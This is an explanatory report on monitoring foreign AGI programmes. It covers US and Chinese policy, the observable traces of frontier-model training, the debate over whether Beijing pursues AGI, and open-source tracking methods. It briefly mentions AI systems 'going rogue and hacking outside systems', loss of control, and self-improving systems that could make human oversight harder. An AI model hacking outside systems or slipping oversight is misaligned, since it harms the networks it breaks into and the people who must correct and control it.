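# AGI programmes under different political systems: monitoring them abroad and the effects of unequal safety standards

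## Why would a government monitor another country's AGI programme?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about when anyone will build it, and some doubt that anyone will, but several companies have declared it their goal and some governments have begun to plan for it. An AGI programme is an organised effort, by a state, a company or both, whose stated or evident aim is to build AGI.

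The basic reason for a government to monitor another country's AGI programme is that it may have to live with the results despite having no say in the programme. For Washington, the programmes to watch are mainly Chinese, while for Beijing, Paris or Delhi they are the American laboratories, which already attract spies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reported testimony by former officials that American agencies have not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology.

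### A goal without a finishing line

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines AGI in much the same way, as systems that can reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Such definitions do not specify which tasks count, whether the comparison is with an average adult or a specialist, how reliable the system has to be, or how much it may cost to run. Two analysts could agree on every test result for a foreign model and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Official terms are also ambiguous. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), whereas researchers usually keep that word for systems far beyond human ability. The usual Chinese term can mean either "general" or "general-purpose"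 AI. A speech or budget line that uses such terms is therefore weak evidence of an AGI programme.

A nuclear test happens at a specific time and place, and even a small one may be detected abroad. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a seismic station in Kazakhstan detected a Chinese test on 22 June 2020, although China had taken steps to hide its testing. No instrument can detect AGI in a comparable way. Analysts looking for new nuclear states could also base their list of signs on earlier nuclear programmes, but there is no accepted example of AGI on which to base a similar list.

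CNAS sorts the choices facing the United States and China into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, or both have it. A government can use this scheme only if it knows which phase it is in, and CNAS acknowledges that the phases might blur if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable". It recommends tracking the inputs to AGI together with key performance thresholds for the most advanced systems. In practice, this means replacing the question of whether AGI has emerged with narrower ones that can be answered, such as how much computing power a laboratory has, what its models can do, and how quickly either is changing.

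### How developers make a frontier model, and what shows from outside

Most people think of frontier models as the steps towards AGI. These are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. To build one, developers start with research ideas about how to design and train it, and with people who can carry those ideas out, of whom there are fairly few. They gather data, chiefly text, computer code and images, and buy or rent many thousands of specialised chips. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During the main training run, it predicts the next fragment of a text, and software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. This cycle repeats across trillions of fragments. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and on problems with checkable answers. This improves its reasoning and adds many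 of its safeguards, which are measures that keep a model from being misused or from acting outside its permitted scope. Finally, developers test the model and usually release it.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for the main run is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × text fragments.

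For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of training text, the rule gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the training run lasts 1.5 million seconds, or a little over 17 days. The run also needs a building, a large supply of electricity, and chips that somebody made and sold, and an outsider can see some of this. With a count of the chips, an outsider can also reverse the calculation to find an upper limit on what their owner could have trained in a given time.

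Every stage leaves some trace, and every trace leaves something open.

| Stage | What an outsider may observe | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | Papers, patents, conference talks | Methods that a laboratory has stopped publishing |
| People | Job advertisements, staff moves, joint authorship | What a team works on after hiring |
| Data | Licensing deals, contracts for data labelling, mass automated queries to a rival's model | Data that a laboratory generates for itself |
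| Chips | Production figures, customs and sales records, cloud contracts | Who finally uses the chips, and for what |
| Training | Construction of data centres, power connections, cooling equipment | Whether the site trains one large model or serves customers |
| Testing | Published test results, safety reports, regulatory filings | Results that stay inside the company |
| Release | The model's behaviour, and sometimes its weights | Better models that the company has not released |

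The mass queries in the third row are a sign of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The developer of the copied model can look for these queries in its own records, so a private company may notice them before any intelligence agency does.

Much of the middle column is open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as papers, job advertisements, tenders and news. (The term is unrelated to open-source software.) States also use human sources and what they call national technical means, their own remote collection by satellite and signals interception. The evidence is best once a company releases a model to the public, because foreign specialists can then test it themselves, especially if the company publishes open weights that anyone can download, run and alter. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part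 of the Commerce Department, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are government bodies with the staff to do this. But such testing is possible only after the model has been built, and a programme that never releases anything leaves only the earlier, more ambiguous traces.

### Four purposes, and the information each one needs

The reason politicians mention most is avoiding strategic surprise, and the standard example is DeepSeek. On 20 January 2025, this Chinese company released R1, a model trained to work through problems step by step. According to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*, published that July, Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the American intelligence agencies were "caught off guard". He thought they had done a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress and that their penetration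 of Chinese technology companies was still low. Warner sees classified material, but this is a legislator's opinion, and the assessments that could confirm or correct it are secret. Secrecy at DeepSeek can hardly be the whole explanation, because the company had published V3, the model on which it built R1, less than four weeks earlier. The agencies seem not to have judged what the public material implied.

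To prevent a repeat, a government needs indications and warning, the intelligence practice of listing observable signs of a development in advance and watching for them. The warning has to come early enough to act on, so analysts have to look towards the upper rows of the table, where the evidence is thinnest. They also need to know how a rival uses a model once it has one. In the same article, Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, saw a "huge gap" in American understanding of how far China had put DeepSeek to military and intelligence use. CNAS makes the related argument that a state would gain power from AGI only once it applied it to valuable tasks at a tolerable cost. A government that tracked only test scores could be surprised by how a rival used its models.

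A programme can also harm other countries unintentionally. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, and CNAS lists large-scale loss of control among five ways AGI could alter the balance between the two powers. *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), an AFP report published by ETV Bharat, refers to cases of AI systems "going rogue and hacking outside systems", and a system that can break into one network through the internet can just as easily reach one in another country. To judge this danger, a foreign government needs to know how a laboratory tests its models, what it allows them to do unsupervised, how well it guards the weights, and who can shut a system down. Satellites show none of this, and benchmark scores show very little. The developer is the best source, but it has a reason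 to withhold details, since a full account of its security would also help a thief.

To enforce export controls, a government needs to know which chips went to which buyer, who uses them now, and whether the buyer passed them on. Much of this monitoring takes place in third countries, including friendly ones, because controlled goods can pass through them. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill still before Congress, suggests what officials would want to know. Section 709 would require the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the American intelligence agencies, to send the President and the intelligence committees a written risk assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of AI technology. The bill defines that technology as American model weights, chipmaking equipment, and the advanced chips and computers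 already on the control list. Each assessment would cover the recipient country's own export controls, its dealings with China and Russia, any known or suspected transfers to them, and the chances of detecting a leak in near real time. The Senate Intelligence Committee argued that one bad export decision could damage American advantages for years, and said it knew of no formal process for giving the President and Congress such an assessment beforehand. Read literally, section 709 applies to every such licence, which would give analysts a heavy workload.

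Finally, negotiators want to know what the other side fears, what it could give up, and which promises could be checked. They also need a reasonable picture of its laboratories and data centres before talks begin, so that they can design verification, the procedures by which each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement. This need has become more immediate. CNAS notes that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Section 709 would require the same 90-day assessment before the United States joined any AI agreement with a foreign government. Public evidence is especially useful here because a negotiator can present it without exposing a source.

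These purposes can conflict. In the same list of recommendations, CNAS proposes both opening diplomatic channels with China on AI and preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first. A laboratory that discovers a foreign agent among its staff is likely to publish less and admit fewer visitors, which would deprive analysts concerned about accidents of some of their best information.

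### What Washington has ordered

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is organised around innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on later measures. The plan deals only briefly with monitoring rivals. It recommends that the intelligence agencies work with the Energy Department, CAISI and White House offices to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may matter for national security. It also recommends that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies regularly compare their own adoption of AI with that of competitors such as China.

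Trump gave a firmer instruction on 5 June 2026, when he signed the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also known as National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). Section 4(e) requires the DNI to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies". The order also covers foreign uses of AI and foreign AI governance and policies, where these threaten American security or competitiveness. The Secretary of State, in consultation with the DNI, must develop a strategy for engaging allies and partners and for sharing the findings with them "as appropriate".

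The memorandum requires intelligence collection across the "AI technology stack", which it defines as hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications. This definition covers most of the stages in the table but leaves out research ideas and people. The memorandum lists governance, so a foreign country's safety rules can be an intelligence target in their own right. Section 4(e) does not mention AGI and sets no deadline, although most of the paragraphs around it give agencies 90 or 120 days.

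The memorandum's order on foreign intelligence collection has attracted little notice. The White House left it out of its summary of the memorandum, and *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, concentrates on contracts, adoption and accountability. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees the central problem as a gap between the memorandum's text and what people believe the administration will carry out. He was referring to accountability, but the doubt applies at least as much to the collection order, which has no date.

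Little of the implementation is visible. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and nothing public appears to confirm that the White House has issued it. Jay Clayton took office as DNI on 3 August, and on 4 October Trump made him head of a new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Clayton is now responsible for judging foreign AI programmes and also leads the effort to keep America ahead of them. This could give analysts better access to people who understand the technology, but it could also bias their estimates, because a close race helps justify the force.

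The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May. Besides section 709, the bill contains a three-year pilot in which the National Security Agency's AI Security Center would share threat intelligence with AI developers, including on foreign attempts to extract a model's capabilities. None of the eleven sections in the bill's AI title would require a regular estimate of how close any foreign programme is to AGI. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version on 20 July, with what its chairman called a "particularly strong focus on the global AI race". According to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*, that bill would fund wider use of frontier models in intelligence collection and strengthen open-source intelligence work.

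Congress passed the intelligence act for fiscal 2025 as part of that year's defence act, so it could pass these provisions the same way, through the fiscal 2027 defence bill. That bill was also unfinished in mid-October 2026, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the full House's text with the Senate Armed Services Committee's. Until Congress acts, the main public order to watch foreign AI is a presidential memorandum, which a later president can rescind, as Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum before it.

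## Which countries are trying to build AGI?

American companies are openly trying to build AGI, several Chinese companies say they are too, and few organisations elsewhere have the chips and money to attempt it. The two governments' intentions are less clear. No American federal programme has AGI as its declared aim, and analysts who read the same Chinese state documents disagree about whether Beijing is pursuing it.

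Company statements, state plans and spending often conflict as evidence of who is trying to build AGI, so it helps to consider each separately. A chief executive who promises AGI may be addressing investors, and a ministry may use a fashionable term in a plan for factory software. Spending is harder to fake, but a large budget shows only that a company could try to build AGI.

### The United States

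In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a high bar, though it leaves out abilities that nobody pays for. Google DeepMind has also declared AGI its goal. The Wire China, a news magazine, described the leading companies as investing hundreds of billions of dollars in reaching it. Outsiders cannot check this closely because company accounts do not separate AGI from the rest of the business. The nearest public figure is capital spending. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony given to a House committee in April 2026, Chan (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. Much of that will pay for computing that customers rent.

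The US government has mostly helped these companies and held back their Chinese rivals. According to The Wire China, the Biden administration restricted chip exports partly because it wanted to reach AGI first. Trump's officials also talk of a race. *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a Brookings podcast episode from June 2026, includes clips of two of them, neither of whom mentions AGI. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep the American lead.

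In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, modelled on the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had given very little evidence that China was racing to AGI. This was a serious objection, because much of the case for a crash programme depends on China having one.

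Others who wanted such a programme offered slightly more detail. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 think-tank memo to the President, called for several Manhattan-style programmes in parallel and acknowledged that the United States had no explicitly named national AGI programme. It listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) as China's "national programs", but both are research institutes and the memo gave no budget for either. It also cited Xi Jinping's wish to lead the world in AI by 2030, which concerns AI in general rather than AGI. The commission's own *Two Loops* (2026) later described a Chinese strategy built on open models and on data from robots, factories and laboratories, and treated it as an alternative route to AI leadership. That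 strategy may seriously challenge American companies, but it is quite different from the race that the commission had wanted Congress to fund.

American companies had their own reasons to promote the idea of a race. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the President that America must win the "AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Wire China reports that companies have used the same argument to ask for more power stations, fewer state laws and access to copyrighted data. The companies' self-interest does not make the argument wrong, so their lobbying does not settle what China is doing.

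### Chinese companies with AGI as a goal

Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. Chan reported that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

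In the second half of 2026, some Chinese developers turned to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better successor, which then does the same. Mint (2026) reported that Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai (Zhipu in China), told employees in July that the company would concentrate on it for two years. By November he was calling it a critical path to AGI and warning that it could make human oversight harder, according to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. Z.ai said in September that about 60 per cent of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising would go to its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. The two would therefore share at most $3 billion.

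Z.ai's results so far are more limited. In *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*, 吕 (2026) reported for the business outlet Yicai that, according to Tang, an agent running on one of the company's models had done most of the work of moving another model onto Chinese-made chips within two weeks, with throughput rising 3.2 times. These figures are the company's own. Tang added that full self-improvement was still far off. Faster serving does not in itself make a model more capable, although Tang expects each completed task to provide training material for the next model.

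CNA also described a road map by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, among others. In the first of five stages, an AI system carries out improvements that engineers have designed. Later it chooses its own upgrades and decides what new information it needs, and in the last stage it keeps refining how it improves itself. The researchers gave no timetable. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, said in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that the idea of AI systems generating ever better ones by themselves was "nonsense", because they would also have to improve their hardware and test themselves exhaustively in the real world. The road map is good evidence of interest, but it does not commit any of these organisations to spending money.

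Tencent has sounded less hurried. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, joined from OpenAI in late 2025. He dismissed worries that the company was behind and called the race a "long-term game" (Deng, 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*).

### Does the Chinese state want AGI?

The case that China is trying to build AGI usually starts with the development plan that its cabinet, the State Council, issued in 2017. The plan called for a "first-mover advantage" in AI and included general AI theory among its research topics. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, argues that AGI then went from a distant research goal to an explicit policy goal. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed the creation of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The city followed in 2023 with measures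 to pool computing power, create open training data and explore "new paths" to general AI. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions, and some winners in Anhui could receive provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars. In April 2025 Shanghai launched its own programme, and Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. That August, the State Council's "AI+" plan set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

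Jamestown does not treat China's effort to spread AI through the economy as evidence against its thesis that China is pursuing AGI, because it sees frontier research and wide deployment as two pillars of one strategy. This makes the thesis hard to refute, since if putting chatbots into factories counts as part of the pursuit of AGI, almost no Chinese AI policy could count against it. The documents are also less explicit than Jamestown's conclusion. Jamestown acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI in his 2018 speech on AI, and the passages it quotes from the AI+ plan are about software agents, scientific models and "AI-native" companies. The Politburo did use the Chinese term in April 2023, but it did so in calling for attention to the development of general AI, which falls short of setting up a programme.

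Chan told Congress that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He said they want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, medicine, science and government, and that Chinese industry is racing to make models cheaper to run, get people to use them, and build AI into physical products. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* made the same argument in March 2026. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* similarly treats wide adoption as a better measure of success than the highest test score. Chan did compare one Chinese effort to the Manhattan Project, the drive to make advanced chips domestically.

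Chan attributes these priorities partly to policy and partly to shortages of chips and capital. The present behaviour of Chinese laboratories fits both explanations. If Beijing prefers useful applications, it will probably keep prioritising them even when it has more chips. But if the laboratories concentrate on efficiency because they lack the resources for anything else, they may turn to larger training runs as soon as they can.

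### What *tongyong rengong zhineng* means

Part of the dispute comes from the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means "general" in the sense of usable for many purposes. Chinese writers use the term both for the human-level systems that English speakers call AGI and for today's large models, which are general only compared with software built for a single job.

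Beijing's 2023 measures use the weaker meaning. They called for "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems", as translated in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025). Large models already existed, so the city cannot have meant only future human-level AI. Similarly, at a meeting in June 2025, China's industry ministry told officials to plan for both "general" and industry-specific large models. The contrast suggests that "general" meant ordinary general-purpose models, although Jamestown took the instruction as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy. Other texts clearly use the stronger meaning. BIGAI's task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, and Wu avoided the ambiguity at Alibaba by using the English letters "AGI" in a Chinese sentence.

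Always translating the Chinese term as "AGI" makes China's plans look more ambitious than they are, while "general-purpose AI" would hide what BIGAI is trying to do. Hannas and colleagues prefer "general artificial intelligence", which is closer to the Chinese, but they define it as AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills, which removes the original's ambiguity. Leaving the term untranslated is safer until the context makes its meaning clear, for instance by showing what the writers contrast it with or what results they would fund.

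People can also mistake American AI policy for AGI policy. An article on China-US Focus, a commentary site, described Trump's first-term order on AI leadership as reinforcing a strategy for leadership "in the AGI domain", but the order dealt with AI in general.

### Routes that do not depend on language models

A Chinese AGI programme might also differ from an American one. Hannas and colleagues found that many senior Chinese scientists doubted that large language models could reach human-level intelligence on their own. Zhu Songchun, BIGAI's founder, compared China's work on these models to climbing Everest when the real goal was the moon. Huang Tiejun, who founded BAAI, named three possible routes: models trained with huge amounts of data and computing power, embodied models, and brain emulation.

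Embodied AI gives a model a body, usually a robot or a vehicle, and lets it learn from the results of its own actions. Developers often use reinforcement learning, which gives the system a numerical reward for actions that help and so makes it more likely to repeat them. Supporters think a system has to interact with its surroundings to learn things that text cannot teach it. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) write in *Embodied AI* that Beijing holds a similar belief and expects real dominance in AI to come from machines that can act in the physical world.

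Zeng Yi at the Chinese Academy of Sciences does brain-inspired research on spiking neural networks. In an ordinary neural network, units pass numbers from layer to layer, and training sends the error back through those layers. Units in a spiking network send brief pulses, as nerve cells do, so the timing of a pulse can carry information. Zeng's colleagues Xu Bo and Pu Muming have suggested that learning rules closer to those of real neurons might improve or replace the computationally intensive step of sending errors backwards.

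It is uncertain how much weight these doubts deserve. Hannas and colleagues had collected them by January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1. Language models have since become much better at the mathematics and reasoning that several of the scientists thought them unfit for. Tang said then that human-level AI would need embodiment, and he now puts self-improvement at the centre of his plans. The evidence from published research is also mixed. Hannas and colleagues reviewed 63 Chinese papers and picked out 24 that dealt with obstacles to getting from language models to general AI. Some of these, such as a survey of how models learn from examples in a prompt, are ordinary language-model research that a Western laboratory could have published.

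State support for the embodied route is easier to document. Beijing's Haidian district adopted a three-year plan for it in 2024. Chan reported that this route was a major priority in the latest national five-year plan and a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund. If the embodied or brain-inspired route led to AGI, analysts who counted only the chips used to train language models might miss it.

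### How the same facts support different readings

Chan cites robots as evidence that China is concentrating on practical uses of AI. American Affairs reports that some Chinese advocates see the same robots as the best route to AGI, but says that perhaps the most influential view in practice is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity.

CNAS tried to deal with such disagreements by examining China through four lenses, each a different interpretation of what is happening there. It concluded that China's approach was probably a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. It judged that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one. An analyst who uses several lenses has to ask how each piece of evidence would look under a rival interpretation.

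| Evidence | If China is pursuing AGI | If China mainly wants useful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Local plans and competitions for *tongyong* AI | Provinces are carrying out a national goal | Provinces are competing to attract AI companies |
| State money for humanoid robots | Robots provide experience that a human-level system needs | Robots help manufacturing, where China is already strong |
| Efficient models with open weights | Laboratories are staying close to the frontier until they have more chips | Cheap models spread quickly through the economy |
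| Alibaba's talk of superintelligence | The company is stating an ambition that the state shares | The company is courting investors, staff and cloud customers |

A verdict of "a mix" is plausible here because ministries, cities, institutes and companies all have their own aims. Stronger evidence of a national AGI programme would be a central budget for it, an official target for human-level performance, or an order giving one laboratory first call on scarce chips. Such an order would be the strongest evidence, because other users would have to go without. Jamestown cites none of these at the national level. The American picture is also uneven, since companies have firm goals but there is no national programme. Panellists quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned against describing the competition as a simple or symmetric race.

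### Europe, the Gulf and other states

The European Union discusses AGI more openly than Beijing does but has far less capacity to build it. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) quote Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who expected AI to approach human reasoning "already next year", and a Commission plan that foresees a leap towards AGI in the next generation of models. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. By their estimate, Europe hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Europe builds some general-purpose models, chiefly at Mistral AI in Paris, but Negele and colleagues fear that it will become deeply dependent on foreign ones.

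Google DeepMind, a leading AGI laboratory, has its headquarters in the United Kingdom, in London, but its American parent company owns it and decides how much computing power it gets. The British government's strength is in testing, which it does through UK AISI. It has also paid for public supercomputers, but these are small compared with those of the largest companies.

In the Gulf, governments or their investment funds back the main developers. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has trained and released the Falcon family of models since 2023, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, offers Arabic-language models. More money is going into hosting computing clusters. OpenAI and its partners announced plans in May 2025 to build a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The cluster depends on American chips and therefore on American export licences. Such a site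 could help train an American AGI without giving the host country control of it.

South Korea pays domestic teams to build national models so that it depends less on foreign suppliers. In Japan, SoftBank says its goal is superintelligence, but it pursues this largely by investing in OpenAI.

### How far can governments direct their companies?

A private laboratory's stated goal matters less if a government can make the laboratory work for it, and the Chinese state has more ways to do this than the American one. When the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a system that can find software flaws automatically, Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it, and Z.ai said in August 2026 that it had done so, according to Mint. Jamestown describes a "new national system" in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance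 turn the results into products. Guangdong's party secretary visited Tencent's headquarters on 8 October to review its AI work, according to VietTimes' *Rời OpenAI về Trung Quốc ở tuổi 27*. The visit shows that party officials are paying attention to Tencent's work, but not necessarily that they are directing it.

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which foreign governments often cite, requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. An intelligence service could plausibly use it to demand a company's user data or model weights, and the company would have little chance of resisting in court. The law covers only intelligence work, so to direct a company's research the state has to rely on funding, licences, access to computing and party influence, none of which can quickly make up for a shortage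 of chips.

The US government can also legally compel companies to cooperate. Intelligence agencies can require communications companies to hand over certain data, under the supervision of a special court. The Defense Production Act lets the President put defence orders ahead of a company's other business, and Biden invoked it in a 2023 executive order that made developers report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. No president has used the act to order a company to build AGI, and one who tried would probably face a court challenge. For now, the government influences AI laboratories mainly through contracts and export rules, and the laboratories lobby it heavily.

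Gulf rulers can direct their AI companies through ownership, but those companies depend on American chip suppliers that the rulers cannot direct. The EU and the UK can regulate any company that sells in their markets, so they have some influence over how a foreign laboratory releases a model but very little over whether it builds one.

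## How can AGI research be tracked from public sources?

Anyone who reads Chinese can learn a good deal about AGI research in China from journals, job advertisements and local newspapers. The hard part is regularly finding the few relevant items among many thousands, instead of looking only after a surprise. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, contains the fullest published design for this work. It describes a prototype "watchboard" for China, which combines a database, automatic searches and human analysts to give early warning of important developments.

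Hannas and colleagues wanted to find out who in China was taking which steps towards general AI, by which they meant broadly capable software that can work independently in new situations, whether or not it resembles human intelligence. They also hoped that good data would prevent overreaction. They feared that people who took Chinese boasts about AI at face value could start a panic like the one during the Cold War, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist.

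### From a seed list to an alert

Tracking starts with a seed list of organisations that analysts already believe to be relevant. Hannas and colleagues chose ten in each of three fields: mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI, and brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine. They based their choices on standing, achievements, published research and declared intentions. They also added Chinese speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors found through a limited search of Chinese journals.

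Analysts store this information in a relational database, which keeps people and organisations in separate, linked tables. An analyst can start from one scientist and move to her employer, her co-authors and their employers. With enough entries, software can map who works with whom.

Tracking researchers through public sources requires entity resolution, which means making sure that each person appears only once in the data. This is especially difficult with Chinese names. The characters 朱松纯 clearly identify BIGAI's founder, but an English-language journal may print only "Zhu, S." CSET explained in a 2023 study that Mandarin has about 1,280 distinct syllables for some 7,000 common characters, and only about a third as many syllables once English spelling drops the tones. Despite decades of experience with this problem, the CSET team could not match 30 per cent of the first authors in English-language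 publications to their Chinese names. Wrong matches can make several people look like one prolific scientist, or hide a scientist who really is prolific.

The next step is a bilingual list of 100 to 200 keywords, including the names of selected scientists. Software periodically searches for these terms in the project's own database, in large collections of scholarly papers, and in news and web pages. It removes duplicates, plots how often each topic appears in the news, and alerts the analysts, who decide whether to follow up on an item and whether to add it to the database. Hannas and colleagues also proposed regular surveys of AI experts, whose answers would determine which results appeared first. In July 2022 much of this was still under construction.

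Hannas and colleagues published a first keyword list, which they expected to revise, and asked outside experts to help. The list shows how easily such a system can return irrelevant results or miss relevant ones. It includes "relative strength index", a measure used by stock traders, apparently because recursive self-improvement is also abbreviated RSI. For "architecture search", the automatic design of neural networks, it gives a Chinese phrase about the architecture of buildings. Recursive self-improvement is listed as 递归自我完善, but Yicai's headline about Tang Jie's work at Z.ai used 递归式自我改进, so an exact search for the listed phrase would have missed one of the clearest recent statements by a Chinese developer.

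### Signs that something is happening

The appendix also lists indicators, which are events and activities that should make an analyst look more closely. Some are obvious, such as bigger budgets, faster chips and new buildings, while others need explaining. Nearly all of the indicators could have an innocent cause.

| Indicator in the 2022 list | Why it might matter | What else could explain it |
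|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers or lines of research "disappear" | The work has become secret | Retirement, a new employer or a change of fashion |
| Known specialists gather in one place | Somebody is assembling a team | A university is expanding |
| Security ministries buy AI software | The state has found a new use for it | Routine surveillance work |
| China breeds and studies more monkeys | Laboratories are mapping brains in order to imitate them | Drug and vaccine testing |
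| More articles try to define "intelligence" | Researchers are debating what to build | A popular chatbot has started a public argument |

Hannas and colleagues distinguish watchboarding, which follows progress towards a defined end, from monitoring, which is largely "observation without expectation". Their project falls between the two because general AI has neither an agreed end point nor a precedent. An analyst can use an alert to decide which institute to examine, but not to judge how far that institute is from AGI.

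### Xiamen: a programme that seemed to have ended

Hugo de Garis, an early AGI researcher, ran an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China. Seth Baum left it out of his 2017 survey of AGI projects because it appeared to have ended when de Garis retired. In 2021 Hannas and colleagues looked into the university again and found a new AI institute with an unusually high number of tenured and tenure-track posts. One of its professors had said that the key to AGI was solving "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Others at the university had prepared slides on the definition of AGI for a Chinese conference in 2020.

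The team also counted papers that Xiamen researchers wrote with organisations known or expected to have AGI programmes. They found 93 with Tencent, 46 with Huawei, 24 with Baidu, 16 with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and 11 with Alibaba. In a separate count, the number of papers on AGI themes fell only temporarily after the old project closed in 2011.

The database clearly helped the team find people and connections that the survey had missed, but it is less certain that it found an AGI programme. As Hannas and colleagues acknowledged, the joint papers show only that the organisations collaborate, and the 93 papers with Tencent are not necessarily all about AGI. They gave no figures for a similar university without a history of AGI research, so readers cannot tell whether Xiamen's links are unusual. The team found no "hot" programme there but concluded that the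 university was moving back towards AGI research "if it ever left it", a conclusion that would be hard to disprove.

### Wuhan: the clues that nobody put together

The project's team openly said it had missed Wuhan, an inland city some 700 miles from Beijing. In mid-2021 the team ranked Chinese organisations by the number of AI papers they had published in domestic journals in 2020. Wuhan University's School of Information Management came second with 1,249, and two other Wuhan universities were in the top 20. The result surprised the team, which had followed Chinese AI for years.

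They had already seen another clue in 2020, when they collected records of state grants for research linking AI and the brain. The grants averaged a little under $120,000 each. The team excluded two awards from this average as outliers, one of $10.2 million (nearly 90 times the average) and one of $2.8 million (about 24 times). Both went to professors at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan. The project should have been looking for outliers like these, even though it was sensible to leave them out of the average.

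In May 2021, a large AI computing centre opened in the city. In the same month, the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced plans for a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform". The team missed the opening and connected these events only later.

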